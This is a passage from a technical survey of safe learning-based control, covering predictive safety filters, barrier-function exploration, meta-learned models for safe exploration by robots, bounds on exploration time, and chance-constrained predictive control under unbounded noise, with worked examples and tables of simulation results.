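| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With a horizon of 15 steps, the safety plan eliminated all the failures and raised the cost by about 7%. With shorter horizons, it made the controller far worse at the task. Koller and colleagues think the controller failed without a safety plan at 5 steps because it did not account for the long-term consequences of its inputs. At 15 steps, they attribute the failures to the optimizer, which often seemed unable to find a solution, leaving the controller with no fallback plan. Such a plan might therefore have prevented some of these failures even without reliable ellipsoids.

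The failure rates correspond to 42, 5 and 9 of 48 runs. Even if the runs were independent, zero failures in 48 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The simulations also used a fixed β = 2, so the theorem's probability does not apply to them.

The closed-loop test by Prajapat and colleagues used a much longer pendulum (10 m) with a limit on its angular velocity. The pendulum started about 57° from upright, already swinging towards the top. Planned feedback reduced L to 0.96, so errors shrank from step to step. The controller ran only one optimizer iteration per time step, which gives an approximate solution, while the theorem assumes that the applied plan satisfies all the constraints. The successful run shows that the method can work in practice, but it doesn't test the 99.9% guarantee.

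### Filtering the inputs of another controller

A safety filter checks the inputs proposed by another controller, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm or a human driver, and changes them only when necessary. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, observe that staying safe often requires less foresight than performing well. Checking that a car can still brake takes only a short plan, but driving it comfortably takes a much longer one.

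At each step, the predictive filter receives a proposed input and searches for a plan that satisfies all the constraints and ends in a terminal safe set. Among such plans, it chooses one whose first input is as close as possible to the proposed input. If a safe plan can start with the proposed input, the filter leaves that input unchanged. When the model is exact, the shifted plan from the previous step guarantees that the filter always finds a solution.

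We can add a filter of this kind, with a four-step horizon, to the example with |u| ≤ 0.2. Three steps remain after the first input, enough to return from any state up to 0.378. If a learning algorithm proposes u = 0.1 at x = 0.1, the next state is at most 0.276, so the filter accepts the input. At x = 0.3, the same input could lead to 0.528, so the filter replaces it with u = −0.05, the closest input that keeps the next state at or below 0.378.

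Schoellig and colleagues describe a simpler variant called model predictive shielding, which simulates a fixed backup policy after the proposed input instead of searching for the best plan. This avoids the optimization, but it rejects any proposed input from which the backup policy can't recover, even if another plan could.

Replacing an unsafe input with the closest safe one can lead to poor performance. Koller and colleagues give the example of a system that starts at 0, moves along the whole numbers by −1, 0 or 1 at each step, and must not go below zero. The cost is lowest at −1, which is forbidden, and next lowest at 1. A controller that ignores the constraint proposes −1 every time, and the filter replaces it with 0, so the system stays at 0 forever when it could have moved to 1. This is one reason they optimize the safety plan and the task together. Wabersich and colleagues also note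 that a filter can slow learning, and suggest penalizing the learning algorithm for the difference between its proposals and the inputs the filter applies.

Their version for uncertain systems uses a linear model, a set that contains the model error with a chosen probability, and noise that may be unbounded. The filter plans for a nominal state z, which follows the linear model without noise, and a feedback rule pulls the real state towards it:

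u = v + K(x − z)

Here v is the planned input and K is a fixed feedback matrix. Most controllers of this type restart z from the measured state at each step, so a large disturbance can leave them without a feasible plan. Wabersich and colleagues instead let z continue from its previous predicted value. The disturbances never affect z, so the shifted plan stays feasible at every step, which gives recursive feasibility. The real state stays near z only with a chosen probability at each separate step, so the chance constraint is pointwise rather than joint.

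### Exploring when no certified input exists

All these methods begin with a backup controller or a terminal safe set. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, do without either by using a control barrier function. This is a known function b(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. In continuous time, the state stays in the safe set if the inputs always satisfy

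ḃ(x, u) ≥ −α(b(x))

where ḃ is the rate of change of b, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(b) = b, for example, b can shrink no faster than exponentially and never reaches zero. The condition concerns only the current moment, so the filter does not have to plan ahead.

Because the dynamics are unknown, the filter uses a confidence set to compute a lower and an upper bound on ḃ for each input. Among the inputs whose lower bound satisfies the condition with a small margin, it normally chooses the one closest to the proposal. If the model is too uncertain, there may be no such input. The controller then applies the input with the highest upper bound for a short time, measures the result and updates the model. Either this input steers the state away from the boundary, or the measurement shows that the upper bound was far too high, which reduces the uncertainty.

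Capone and colleagues prove that only a limited number of such measurements are necessary before the filter works again. The extra margin keeps the state away from the boundary while the filter works, and a known limit on the system's speed gives the controller a minimum time before it could reach it. If the measurements follow one another quickly enough, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ. (The printed theorem has the inequality for the sampling time the wrong way round, but the explanation and simulations in the paper make clear that faster sampling is safer.)

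The proof assumes that at every state some input satisfies the barrier condition for the true dynamics by some margin. The designer must therefore know that a safe input exists at every state, but doesn't need to know which one it is. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can seem strict, and suggest starting with a smaller safe set that is easier to control.

In a cruise-control simulation, the barrier function was the distance to the car in front minus 1.8 times the speed. The filter often had no certified input at first, but after about six seconds it needed no more exploration. A simulated quadrotor stopped needing exploration after about two seconds. Neither system left its safe set in these runs, which used a sampling interval of 10⁻⁵ seconds. Capone and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from different starting states at various sampling rates. At low rates the method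 sometimes failed, though less often than one that explored with random inputs. Few real machines could measure their motion and update a Gaussian process 100,000 times a second, which is a serious practical obstacle to replacing the backup controller with exploration.

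## How can a robot learn enough to make an unsafe task safe?

Sometimes a controller cannot certify any plan for its task at the start because its confidence set is too wide. It then has to explore first, in a way that is both safe and informative. Suppose the controller in the running example, x⁺ = ax + u + w with a = â ± 0.161 and no input limit, has to hold the state at 0.9. The highest set-point it can certify is 0.79, and certifying 0.9 would take an interval of about ±0.05. It can reach that precision with about 70 more measurements at 0.79, but would need about 4,000 at 0.1, where a has little effect on the next state.

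Lew and colleagues designed their 2020 framework for robots in this position, such as a free-flying space station robot that has just picked up a payload of unknown mass. Learning-based MPC usually requires the first planning problem to have a solution. In their framework, the robot instead explores within certified limits until a route to the goal passes the safety check, and then takes it.

### Features learned from related systems

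The unknown dynamics g depend on properties ξ, such as the payload's mass, that stay fixed during a run but differ between runs. For each state coordinate i, the model is

gᵢ(x, u) = θᵢᵀφᵢ(x, u)

as in the linear case, but a neural network now computes the features φᵢ. The weights θᵢ form the network's last layer. The model comes from an earlier method called ALPACA, a form of meta-learning, which means training a model so that it can adapt quickly to a new task.

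Training takes place offline, on recorded or simulated trajectories from many related systems. For each system, the model predicts every next state from the earlier ones and updates θ as it goes, as it will on the real robot. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability the model assigns to the observed next states. This produces the features and a starting distribution for θ, with mean θ̄₀ and covariance σ²Λ₀⁻¹.

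On the robot, the features stay fixed and only θ changes. Because the model is linear in θ, the update is a ridge regression that starts from θ̄₀ instead of zero, and the self-normalized confidence set applies. The set uses the matrix Λₜ = Λ₀ + φ₀φ₀ᵀ + … + φₜ₋₁φₜ₋₁ᵀ in place of Vₜ. Other methods adapt the whole network online, but Lew and colleagues point out that this makes guarantees hard to obtain because the fitting problem is non-convex.

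The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. For every possible ξ, some θ reproduces g exactly at all permitted states and inputs.
2. The starting distribution is wide enough. If ξ comes from the same distribution as in training, the true θ for each coordinate lies in a starting ellipsoid with probability at least 1 − δ/(2m), where m is the number of state coordinates.
3. The noise is sub-Gaussian with a known scale and also has a known hard limit.
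4. The robot starts in a safe set X₀, and a known backup controller keeps it there for every possible ξ and every allowed noise value.

Engineers can test the first two assumptions on held-out data before deploying the robot. They can also relax the first if they know a bound on the error of the features. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* proves such a bound for sines and cosines on a fixed grid of frequencies. Because of the second assumption, the final probability covers the random choice of payload as well as the noise.

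### Exploring, then performing the task

The framework alternates between two optimization problems. Both use the reachable sets R₁, …, Rₙ of a plan with n steps. The first problem looks for a route to the goal region G:

minimize ℓ(μ₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(μₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁)

subject to R₁, …, Rₙ ⊆ X, Rₙ ⊆ G and every uₖ ∈ U

Here μₖ is the centre of the k-th reachable set, ℓ is a cost such as fuel, and X excludes all obstacles. The second problem has the same constraints except that the plan must end in the safe set, so Rₙ ⊆ X₀ replaces Rₙ ⊆ G. Its objective rewards information. For each planned step it adds up, over the state coordinates,

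½ log(1 + φᵢᵀ Λₜ⁻¹ φᵢ)

which is what one measurement would reveal about g if the noise and the starting distribution were Gaussian. In the running example, a measurement at x = 0.79 is worth about 58 times as much as one at x = 0.1. In the experiments, the objective also penalizes large inputs, high speeds and distance from the centre of X₀ at the end of the plan.

The sum calculates the information from each step as if it were the only one, so it overstates the value of repeated measurements. Ten measurements with the same features, where φᵀΛ⁻¹φ = 1, count as 3.5 units of information, although together they provide only 1.2. Lew and colleagues found the approximation good enough to guide exploration.

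Each round has three steps:

1. The robot tries to solve the first problem for a range of horizons. If it finds a solution, it carries out that plan and finishes the task.
2. Otherwise it solves the second problem for several horizons and carries out the most informative plan.
3. Back in X₀, it updates θ with the new data and starts the next round.

Under the switching rule, the robot begins the task as soon as the planner can certify a route, with no threshold on uncertainty. Unlike an MPC controller, it carries out each plan to the end.

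### What the theorem promises

Under the four assumptions, Lew and colleagues prove that a robot that learns while it works never violates a constraint and always has a next plan, jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. Their guarantee that the robot eventually completes the task is conditional. If the planner can certify a route to the goal at some point, the robot will reach the goal without having violated any constraint.

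The safety proof is the one given earlier for tubes. Because the event E covers all times, the guarantee holds for any number of rounds, even if the robot explores forever, as it might when an obstacle blocks the only path to the goal.

The proof of the second promise requires at least one acceptable plan from every state in X₀, and it uses a single step of the backup controller as that plan. The fourth assumption doesn't quite guarantee that this plan is acceptable, because it covers only possible payloads, while the planner checks every θ in the confidence set, which may include values that match no possible payload. The robot could avoid the problem by applying the backup controller without checking it, since the assumption guarantees that the real system stays in X₀.

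However, the robot may learn nothing from a single step of the backup controller. In the running example, a backup controller that holds the state near zero satisfies every constraint but hardly improves the estimate of a. The exploration problem maximizes information but sets no minimum, so even with the proof's guarantee, a robot could remain safe and never become able to do its job. Lew and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the task eventually becomes feasible. They expect this to hold if exploration keeps reducing the uncertainty, and in their experiments the planner did eventually find a route when the task was possible with perfect knowledge.

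### Reachable sets from random samples

The theorem applies to exact reachable sets, or to larger sets that contain them, but the implementation uses sampled approximations that are neither. It draws M values of θ from the confidence set and M noise sequences, simulates the plan with each pair, and takes the convex hull of the resulting states at each step (the smallest convex set that contains them). Each simulation keeps the same θ throughout, as in the function-sampling methods described earlier.

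Lew and colleagues rejected the step-by-step alternative, the ellipsoid method described earlier (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*). They said it would be so conservative for their robots that the planner would never certify a route to the goal, even if the designer knew exactly how fast g can change.

The convex hull of finitely many simulations is usually too small, though. Suppose a future state depends on θ in only one direction of a 32-dimensional ellipsoid. If 2,500 samples are spread evenly over the ellipsoid's surface, the furthest typically gets only about 57% of the way to the edge in that direction. The true θ will often lie well inside the ellipsoid, and the obstacle check adds some margin by enclosing the samples in a box and the box in another ellipsoid, but neither guarantees safety.

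The proof therefore doesn't cover this step. The sampled sets converge to the convex hulls of the true reachable sets as M grows without limit, but the paper gives no guarantee for a finite M. Lew and colleagues mention a 2021 extension that provides one. For Gaussian process models, Prajapat and colleagues later proved the finite-sample result described above, which puts a margin around every simulated trajectory.

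### Training for smaller confidence sets

A wide confidence set means more exploration before the task can begin, so Lew and colleagues add two penalties, or regularizers, to the offline training. To see how they work, it helps to look at the part of the radius β that comes from the starting distribution:

σ √(ρₜ χ²), with ρₜ = λmax(Λ₀) / λmin(Λₜ)

Here λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and χ² is the 1 − δ/(2m) quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. For 32 features, six state coordinates and δ = 0.1, the square root of χ² is about 7.4, and the noise part of β starts at about 3.1σ. The total radius therefore starts at about 10.5σ if all the eigenvalues of Λ₀ are equal, and at about 77σ if the largest is 100 times the smallest.

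The first regularizer penalizes ‖I − WᵀW‖² for every weight matrix W in the network, which encourages features that don't duplicate one another. More varied features can represent more systems, as the first assumption requires. They also help shrink the radius. If two features were identical, no data could separate their weights, so λmin(Λₜ) would never grow and ρₜ would stay large.

The second regularizer penalizes the product tr(Λ₀⁻²) · tr(Λₜ⁻²), where Λₜ is the matrix at the end of a training trajectory. If no eigenvalue of Λ₀ exceeds 1, this product is an upper bound on ρₜ², so reducing it pushes the radius down. Lew and colleagues also tried to penalize the determinants in the noise part of the radius, but this did not improve performance. Neither regularizer weakens the guarantee as long as the trained model still meets the first two assumptions.

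### Tests on an arm and a free-flying robot

In the first simulation, a three-link robot arm with uncertain masses and inertias had to swing to a goal region without its tip touching two spherical obstacles. Lew and colleagues ran the method once with a light arm and once with a heavy one, using 2,500 samples and the theoretical value of β. The light arm weighed less than the model predicted, so it rose unexpectedly at first. It made a second exploratory movement before going to the goal. Both arms satisfied all constraints. A baseline that allowed for noise but not for model error headed straight for the goal but missed it and violated constraints.

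Lew and colleagues say that an even lighter arm would have left the safe set within a second. Each link of the light arm weighed 1.85 kg, but the training range went down to 1.75 kg, so the fourth assumption seems to fail for the lightest arms in the range.

The main test used a planar free-flying robot to carry an unknown payload between obstacles. The total mass varied between 25 and 60 kg, and the centre of mass could shift by up to 7.5 cm in each direction. Each setting had 250 randomized runs over four obstacle layouts. The planner used no feedback so that the runs would test the confidence sets more directly.

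One baseline planned with the average θ from training and accounted only for noise. Another replaced the neural network with 128 random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines with randomly chosen frequencies. In the table, full success means the robot reached the goal, the robot satisfied every constraint, and the optimizer found a plan in every round.

| Method | Collided | Broke a state limit | Missed the goal | Full success |
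|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise, δ = 0.1 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Low noise, δ = 0.2 | 4.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 93.6% |
| Low noise, δ = 0.5 | 5.2% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 93.2% |
| Low noise, average θ | 60.4% | 0.4% | 77.2% | 19.6% |
| Low noise, Fourier features, δ = 0.1 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 31.2% | 59.6% |
| High noise, δ = 0.1 | 7.6% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 90.0% |
| High noise, δ = 0.2 | 8.4% | 0% | 4.4% | 89.6% |
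| High noise, δ = 0.5 | 12.4% | 0.8% | 9.2% | 82.8% |
| High noise, average θ | 41.2% | 0.4% | 60.8% | 37.2% |
| High noise, Fourier features, δ = 0.1 | 16.0% | 4.4% | 34.8% | 54.4% |

The framework's success rate comfortably exceeded its target of 1 − δ in every setting except high noise with δ = 0.1, where it was exactly 90%. With a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points, the true rate there could be below the target. Further runs with both regularizers and 2,500 samples had success rates of 93.2%, 90.5% and 88.8% for the three values of δ.

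With low noise, the failure rate stayed between 6% and 7% whether δ was 0.1 or 0.5. If the failures came from confidence sets that missed the true θ, they should have become more common as δ rose. Lew and colleagues suspect that most of them came from sampled reachable sets that were too small. This sampling is the one step that the proof leaves out. These runs used 1,000 samples instead of 2,500, and in a separate comparison the success rate rose with the number of samples.

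With the Fourier baseline, the planner found a seemingly safe route after one exploration phase in every run, but the robot then collided in 16% of runs. The neural-network version needed more than two phases on average in most settings. Lew and colleagues calibrated the baseline's starting distribution too, and they attribute its poor results to features that could not represent the dynamics well.

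The second regularizer made the robot reach the goal sooner on average, as intended, and the success rate stayed above the target. With high noise, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the average number of exploration phases from 2.4 to 2.0.

Lew and colleagues also tested the framework on a real free-flying robot of about 16 kg, which floats on air bearings over a granite table. Its thrusters produce at most 0.4 newtons each, and the table has a slight tilt that the robot had to learn. Unlike in the simulation, the planner included a feedback rule. In the experiment they describe in detail, the robot first drifted with almost no thrust, which revealed the tilt. It then made two more exploratory movements with larger forces to learn its mass and inertia, and reached the goal without violating a constraint. A controller that ignored model error hit obstacles even though it used the same kind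 of feedback. In other runs, the robot went on to a second goal without further exploration.

Planning an exploration phase took about five seconds, during which a simple controller held the robot in place. Some runs never reached the goal because noisy measurements distorted the model, the optimizer failed or the gas tanks ran low. In those cases the robot kept exploring safely near its starting point, so the first two promises held but the third did not. The paper gives no success rate for the hardware.

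### Bounding the time spent exploring

A bound on exploration time requires every exploration phase to provide a minimum amount of information. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues, 2026) builds on the framework of Lew and colleagues and proves such a bound for a simpler class of systems. Its model is a recurrent neural network, which carries a hidden state from one time step to the next. The paper assumes that this state's dynamics are known exactly and free of noise. The only uncertainty is in the last layer, y = θᵀx, which turns the hidden state into physical outputs such as temperature and power.

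This restriction makes exploration much easier to analyse. Because the controller has an exact model of how its inputs move the hidden state, it always reaches the informative states it plans to visit and doesn't need a tube. For safety, it only has to check that the confidence interval for y stays within the limits at every planned state.

Call a state informative if the error bound there is at least ε, a tolerance chosen by the designer:

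βₜ √(xᵀ Λₜ⁻¹ x) ≥ ε

A measurement multiplies det(Λₜ) by 1 + xᵀΛₜ⁻¹x, so each informative one multiplies it by at least 1 + ε²/βₜ². After n of them,

(1 + ε²/β²)ⁿ ≤ det(Λ) / det(Λ₀)

where β and Λ are the latest values. If the states are bounded and informative measurements are never more than a fixed number of steps apart, the right side grows no faster than a power of n. The left side grows much faster, because β² increases only like log n. The inequality must therefore fail beyond some n, which limits the number of informative measurements. Boca de Giuli and colleagues prove this with the equivalent argument in terms of information gain.

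In the running example with ε = 0.05, each informative measurement raises V by at least 2.1%. Once V has grown from 4 to about 46, no permitted state is informative, so exploration can include at most about 115 informative measurements.

The controller also has to know when to stop. At each decision point it solves two further planning problems. The pessimistic one accepts only certified plans and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost. The optimistic one may choose any θ in the confidence set, and accepts a plan if the limits hold with a margin of 2ε for some such θ. On the event E, the pessimistic cost is at least what its plan will really cost, while the optimistic cost is no higher than that of the best plan that keeps the 2ε margin on the true system. Exploration ends when the two costs differ by at most

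ξ = 2LεH

where H is the planning horizon and L limits how fast the cost changes with y. (Here ξ is a threshold, not a payload.) The certified plan then costs at most ξ more than that best plan. The controller can stop before it has learned the whole system, and it explores again if, for example, a new target takes it into unfamiliar territory.

The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every planning problem has a solution, that the outputs always stay within their limits, that each exploration phase ends after a bounded number of rounds, and that the resulting plans are close to optimal. It also requires a terminal safe set that never shrinks.

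The robot also seems to need a path of safe plans from the certified ones to the good ones. The proof that low uncertainty makes the good plans certifiable uses an uncertified plan right next to the certified ones. If a good plan is far from all of them, with only unsafe plans in between, safe exploration might never find it. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* explicitly excludes such cases, and its guarantee covers only policies that can be changed gradually into a certified one while remaining safe throughout.

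Boca de Giuli and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated district heating network for one day, with a planning horizon of two hours. Keeping the supply temperature at 80 °C, as is common in practice, cost €7,459. Operation cost €7,200 with a controller given the exact θ and €7,208 with the learning controller, which therefore achieved about 97% of the possible saving. The learning controller stopped exploring at around 4 a.m., and all outputs stayed within their limits. However, it was given the correct hidden layers, so the simulation didn't test the assumption that they are known.

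For a robot with an unknown payload, the state dynamics are uncertain, so the robot may miss the informative state it was aiming for. The earlier *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) bounds the exploration time when the constraints are unknown, but requires known dynamics. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* removes that requirement by using the fact that the robot learns something whether or not it ends up where a model in the confidence set predicted. If it ends up close to the prediction, it has reached an informative region as planned. Otherwise, the model must have been noticeably wrong somewhere along the path, where the robot has now collected data.

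For this to work, the planned state must be uncertain enough to allow for the robot's deviation from its plan. To be sure of one measurement where the uncertainty is at least ε, the planner must aim for an uncertainty of

ε + M(1 + q + … + qᴴ⁻¹)(ε + w̄), with q = L + M

where w̄ is the noise limit, L limits how much the dynamics magnify distances in one step, and M limits how fast the uncertainty changes from one state to another. With q = 1.1, M = 0.1, w̄ = 0.01 and a horizon of 20 steps, this threshold cannot fall below about 0.057, however small ε is. Noise therefore limits how precisely the method is guaranteed to learn the dynamics, and if q exceeds 1, the limit grows exponentially with the horizon. The theorem also assumes that the robot can steer from any state in its safe set to any other within a fixed time.

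Under these assumptions, exploration ends after a bounded time, and the robot's policy is then close to optimal over a finite horizon. Such a policy completes the task only if the robot can reach the goal within that horizon. For squared-exponential kernels and m state coordinates, the number of samples grows like (1/ε²)(log(1/ε))²ᵐ, where ε is now the performance tolerance. The paper also proves that no algorithm can reduce the exponent 2m below m/2.

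The paper compares this approach with a two-phase controller in simulations of a drone following a heart-shaped path and a car on a racetrack. The two-phase controller explored for the first 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before starting the task. The new algorithm explores only where better knowledge could help with the task, and its total deviation from a controller with perfect knowledge was about a tenth of the two-phase controller's.

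## What can be promised when the noise has no upper limit?

Most of the joint guarantees described so far require a hard limit on the noise, but some disturbances have no credible limit. Engineers often model wind gusts and sensor errors as Gaussian, and a Gaussian variable can be arbitrarily large. No plan covers every such disturbance, so the designer has to settle for a weaker guarantee: joint safety over a fixed number of steps, pointwise safety, or a limit on the average rate of violations.

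### Why safety for ever is out of reach

Gaussian noise that enters at full strength at every step will almost certainly push the state out of a bounded X eventually. If the chance of leaving X is at least p at every step, the probability of staying in X for T steps is at most (1 − p)ᵀ.

How soon this matters depends on how far the state is kept from the limit. In the running example, x⁺ = ax + u + w with |x| ≤ 1, suppose the controller knows a and the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.05. If the controller steers the state to zero, a violation requires a noise value of 20 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁹ per step and will never happen in practice. At a set-point of 0.9, the limit is two standard deviations away. About 2.3% of steps then violate it, and the chance of completing 100 steps without a violation is about 10%.

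In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove when a system with known, continuous dynamics and bounded noise can stay safe for ever. Some starting state has a positive chance of staying in a bounded safe set for ever if and only if the set contains a robust invariant set, a region that no possible noise value can push the state out of. Guaranteeing even a 1% chance of staying safe for ever therefore requires such a region. Their certificates use noise samples to bound the chance of reaching the region safely within a finite time, after which the state stays safe. Gaussian noise of constant strength leaves no bounded region invariant. An older result on Markov processes, which Wu and colleagues cite, then implies that the probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every starting state.

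Noise that weakens as the state settles is an exception. Cordiano and colleagues consider systems in which the average squared state decays geometrically:

E[xₜ²] ≤ c ρᵗ x₀², with ρ < 1

If a violation requires x² ≥ b, Markov's inequality limits its probability at step t to cρᵗx₀²/b. Over all steps, these probabilities add up to at most cx₀²/(b(1 − ρ)). For example, suppose x⁺ = (0.5 + 0.5w)x, where w is a standard Gaussian. The average squared state halves at each step, so the probability of ever leaving |x| ≤ 1 is at most 2x₀². If the state starts within 0.158 of zero, it stays within the limits forever with probability at least 95%. This exception covers only systems whose noise shrinks as the state approaches its target, which isn't true of a drone in wind.

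### Joint safety over a fixed number of steps

*Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) defines safety over an infinite horizon only for bounded noise. When the noise is unbounded, it uses the exit probability, which is the chance that the state leaves the safe set within T steps. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) also uses the exit probability, for systems with Gaussian noise in both the motion and the measurements. Its controller stays as close as possible to a given sequence of inputs while keeping the exit probability below a chosen level.

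The simplest way to limit the exit probability is to divide δ among the steps. This relies on Boole's inequality, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For δ = 5% over 1,000 steps, each step may have a violation probability of 0.005%. With Gaussian noise and a limit on one side, the margin rises from 1.64σ to 3.89σ. In the running example with a known, the state under feedback is the set-point plus the latest noise value, so the margins translate directly into set-points:

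| Steps | Allowed violation probability per step | Margin | Highest set-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64σ | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.29σ | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3.89σ | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 5.33σ | 0.73 |

The margin grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long runs are affordable.

Boole's inequality is almost exact here because violations at different steps are independent. An exact calculation for 1,000 steps also gives a margin of about 3.89σ. If a single random offset with standard deviation σ instead persisted throughout the run, a margin of 1.64σ would be enough for any number of steps, and dividing δ among the steps would more than double that margin. Model error is an offset of this kind, so it makes sense to cover it with one event E for the whole run and divide only the risk from noise.

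Suppose that a is unknown again, with the same data as before. The designer could allow a 1% chance that the confidence set fails and a 4% chance that the noise exceeds its bound at some point in 1,000 steps. On E, the model error contributes at most 0.172, and the noise stays below 0.197 throughout the run with probability at least 96%. A set-point of 0.63 then keeps the system safe at all 1,000 steps with probability at least 95%. The same guarantee over a million steps requires lowering the set-point to 0.56.

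The shares of δ need not be equal. Suppose a drone spends 10 of its 1,000 steps in a narrow gap. If those steps share 4% and the other 990 share 1%, the margin in the gap falls from 3.89σ to 2.65σ, while the margin elsewhere rises only to 4.26σ. Iterative risk allocation methods search for a good division automatically.

Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, avoid Boole's inequality by calculating the probability of a safe mission exactly. For a fixed control rule, let Vₖ(x) be the chance that the rest of the mission is safe if the state at step k is x. At the last step, V is 1 inside X and 0 outside. Working backwards,

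Vₖ(x) = average of Vₖ₊₁(xₖ₊₁) over the next state, with zero for any next state outside X

Optimizing the control rule under a limit on V₀ is much harder, because the controller has to track a whole function as an extra state. Wang and Gros also warn that authors use "joint chance constraint" for three different things: several limits at one step, all steps of a mission, or only the steps within the planning horizon. A guarantee of 95% safety over the next 20 steps, even when the controller plans again after each step, does not guarantee 95% safety for the mission.

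Replanning can also make the safety requirement infeasible. Suppose a plan has a 95% chance of a safe mission. With probability 1/16, a strong gust at the first step reduces the chance to 80%, and otherwise a calm step raises it to 96%. The average is still 95%, so the original promise holds. But if the controller is required to maintain 95% at every step, it may have no acceptable plan after the gust. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) therefore defines recursive feasibility in terms of the expected probability of a safe mission.

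In 2022 Wang and Gros knew of no stochastic MPC scheme that rigorously guaranteed joint safety for a whole mission. Liu, Ma and Chen provide one for nonlinear systems with known dynamics and sub-Gaussian noise in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025). Their controller tracks the real state and a nominal state that receives the same inputs but no noise. They compute a radius rₜ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real state stays within rₜ of the nominal state at all T steps. The planner shrinks X by this radius and keeps the nominal state inside the smaller set. No noise enters the nominal dynamics directly, so after each input the nominal state is exactly where the plan predicted. The usual shifted plan therefore remains feasible, provided that a first plan exists and every plan ends in a suitable terminal set.

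The radius depends on L, the most by which the dynamics can magnify the distance between two states in one step when both receive the same input. For L < 1 and n state coordinates, one version of the bound is

rₜ = σ √((1 − L²ᵗ)/(1 − L²)) · √((2 log(2T/δ) − n log(1 − s))/s)

where s is any number between 0 and 1. With L = 0.9, n = 2, T = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the best choice of s gives a radius of about 12σ late in the run. Raising the required probability to 99.99% increases it to only about 15σ, as does extending the run to a million steps at 95%. If L is greater than 1, however, the tube grows exponentially. With L = 1.1, the radius is already about 54σ after 20 steps. A designer can often reduce L by building a stabilizing feedback rule into the system first.

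The controller's reaction to noise does not affect the radius. The planner's inputs depend on past noise because it uses the measured state to estimate future cost. But both states receive the same input at each step, so the distance between them depends only on the original dynamics and the noise. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier work left it unclear whether L should describe the system with or without the planner's feedback.

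### Pointwise safety without a time limit

A pointwise chance constraint can hold indefinitely under Gaussian noise because each step has its own allowed probability of failure. The main difficulty is keeping the planner feasible. *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2024) uses the same arrangement of a real and a nominal state, with a separate probability bound for each step. It assumes known nonlinear dynamics and allows any noise distribution with mean zero and variance below a known limit.

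Requiring so little of the noise is expensive. Wang, Hoang and Gros (2024), in *Robustifying Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems with Chance Constraints*, also guarantee pointwise safety, for known linear dynamics and noise of which the designer knows only the mean and covariance. Their confidence region comes from Chebyshev's inequality and extends √(n/δ) standard deviations for a state with n coordinates. With a sub-Gaussian assumption, the factor for a single limit is √(2 log(1/δ)), as Ao, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise*, show. For one coordinate, the margins are:

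| What the designer knows about the noise | δ = 5% | δ = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| It is Gaussian with standard deviation σ | 1.64σ | 3.89σ |
| It is sub-Gaussian with scale σ | 2.45σ | 4.45σ |
| It has standard deviation σ | 4.47σ | 141σ |

The right-hand column corresponds to a 5% risk divided among 1,000 steps. A designer who knows only the variance can satisfy a pointwise constraint at 95%, but a joint constraint soon becomes impossible to satisfy as the run gets longer.

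Ao and colleagues treat linear systems with known dynamics and pointwise constraints. The noise can affect both the motion and the measurements, and its distribution may change over time, as when a camera's errors depend on what it sees. Instead of one scale σ for all directions, they use a matrix Σ:

E[exp(vᵀw)] ≤ exp(vᵀΣv/2), for every vector v

Multiplying the noise by a matrix A changes Σ to AΣAᵀ, and adding fresh noise adds that noise's matrix to the result. The planner can therefore propagate Σ like an ordinary covariance, even though the distribution isn't Gaussian. Σ can also hold a different scale for each component. If the noise has scale 1 in position and 0.1 in speed, the single number often used instead would have to be 1, which overstates the uncertainty in speed tenfold.

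The method was tested on a mass on a spring, a simplified rocket landing and a simulated spine operation in which a robot positions a drill. In a prediction test with a target of 95%, the sub-Gaussian sets contained the spring system's state at least 99.0% of the time at every step, and the rocket's at least 98.6%. At their worst steps, sets based on a Gaussian model contained the state only 89.4% of the time for the spring and 63.6% for the rocket. The rocket's noise became seven times stronger near the ground, which the Gaussian model didn't take into account.

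The controllers then performed each task 100 times. The table gives the violation rate at the worst time step (the limit was 5%) and the average cost.

| Noise model | Spring: worst violation rate | Spring: cost | Rocket: worst violation rate | Rocket: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10% | 3.10 | 1% | 2,910.5 |
| Sub-Gaussian | 5% | 3.84 | 0% | 3,014.8 |
| Variance only | 0% | 6.34 | 0% | 3,877.6 |

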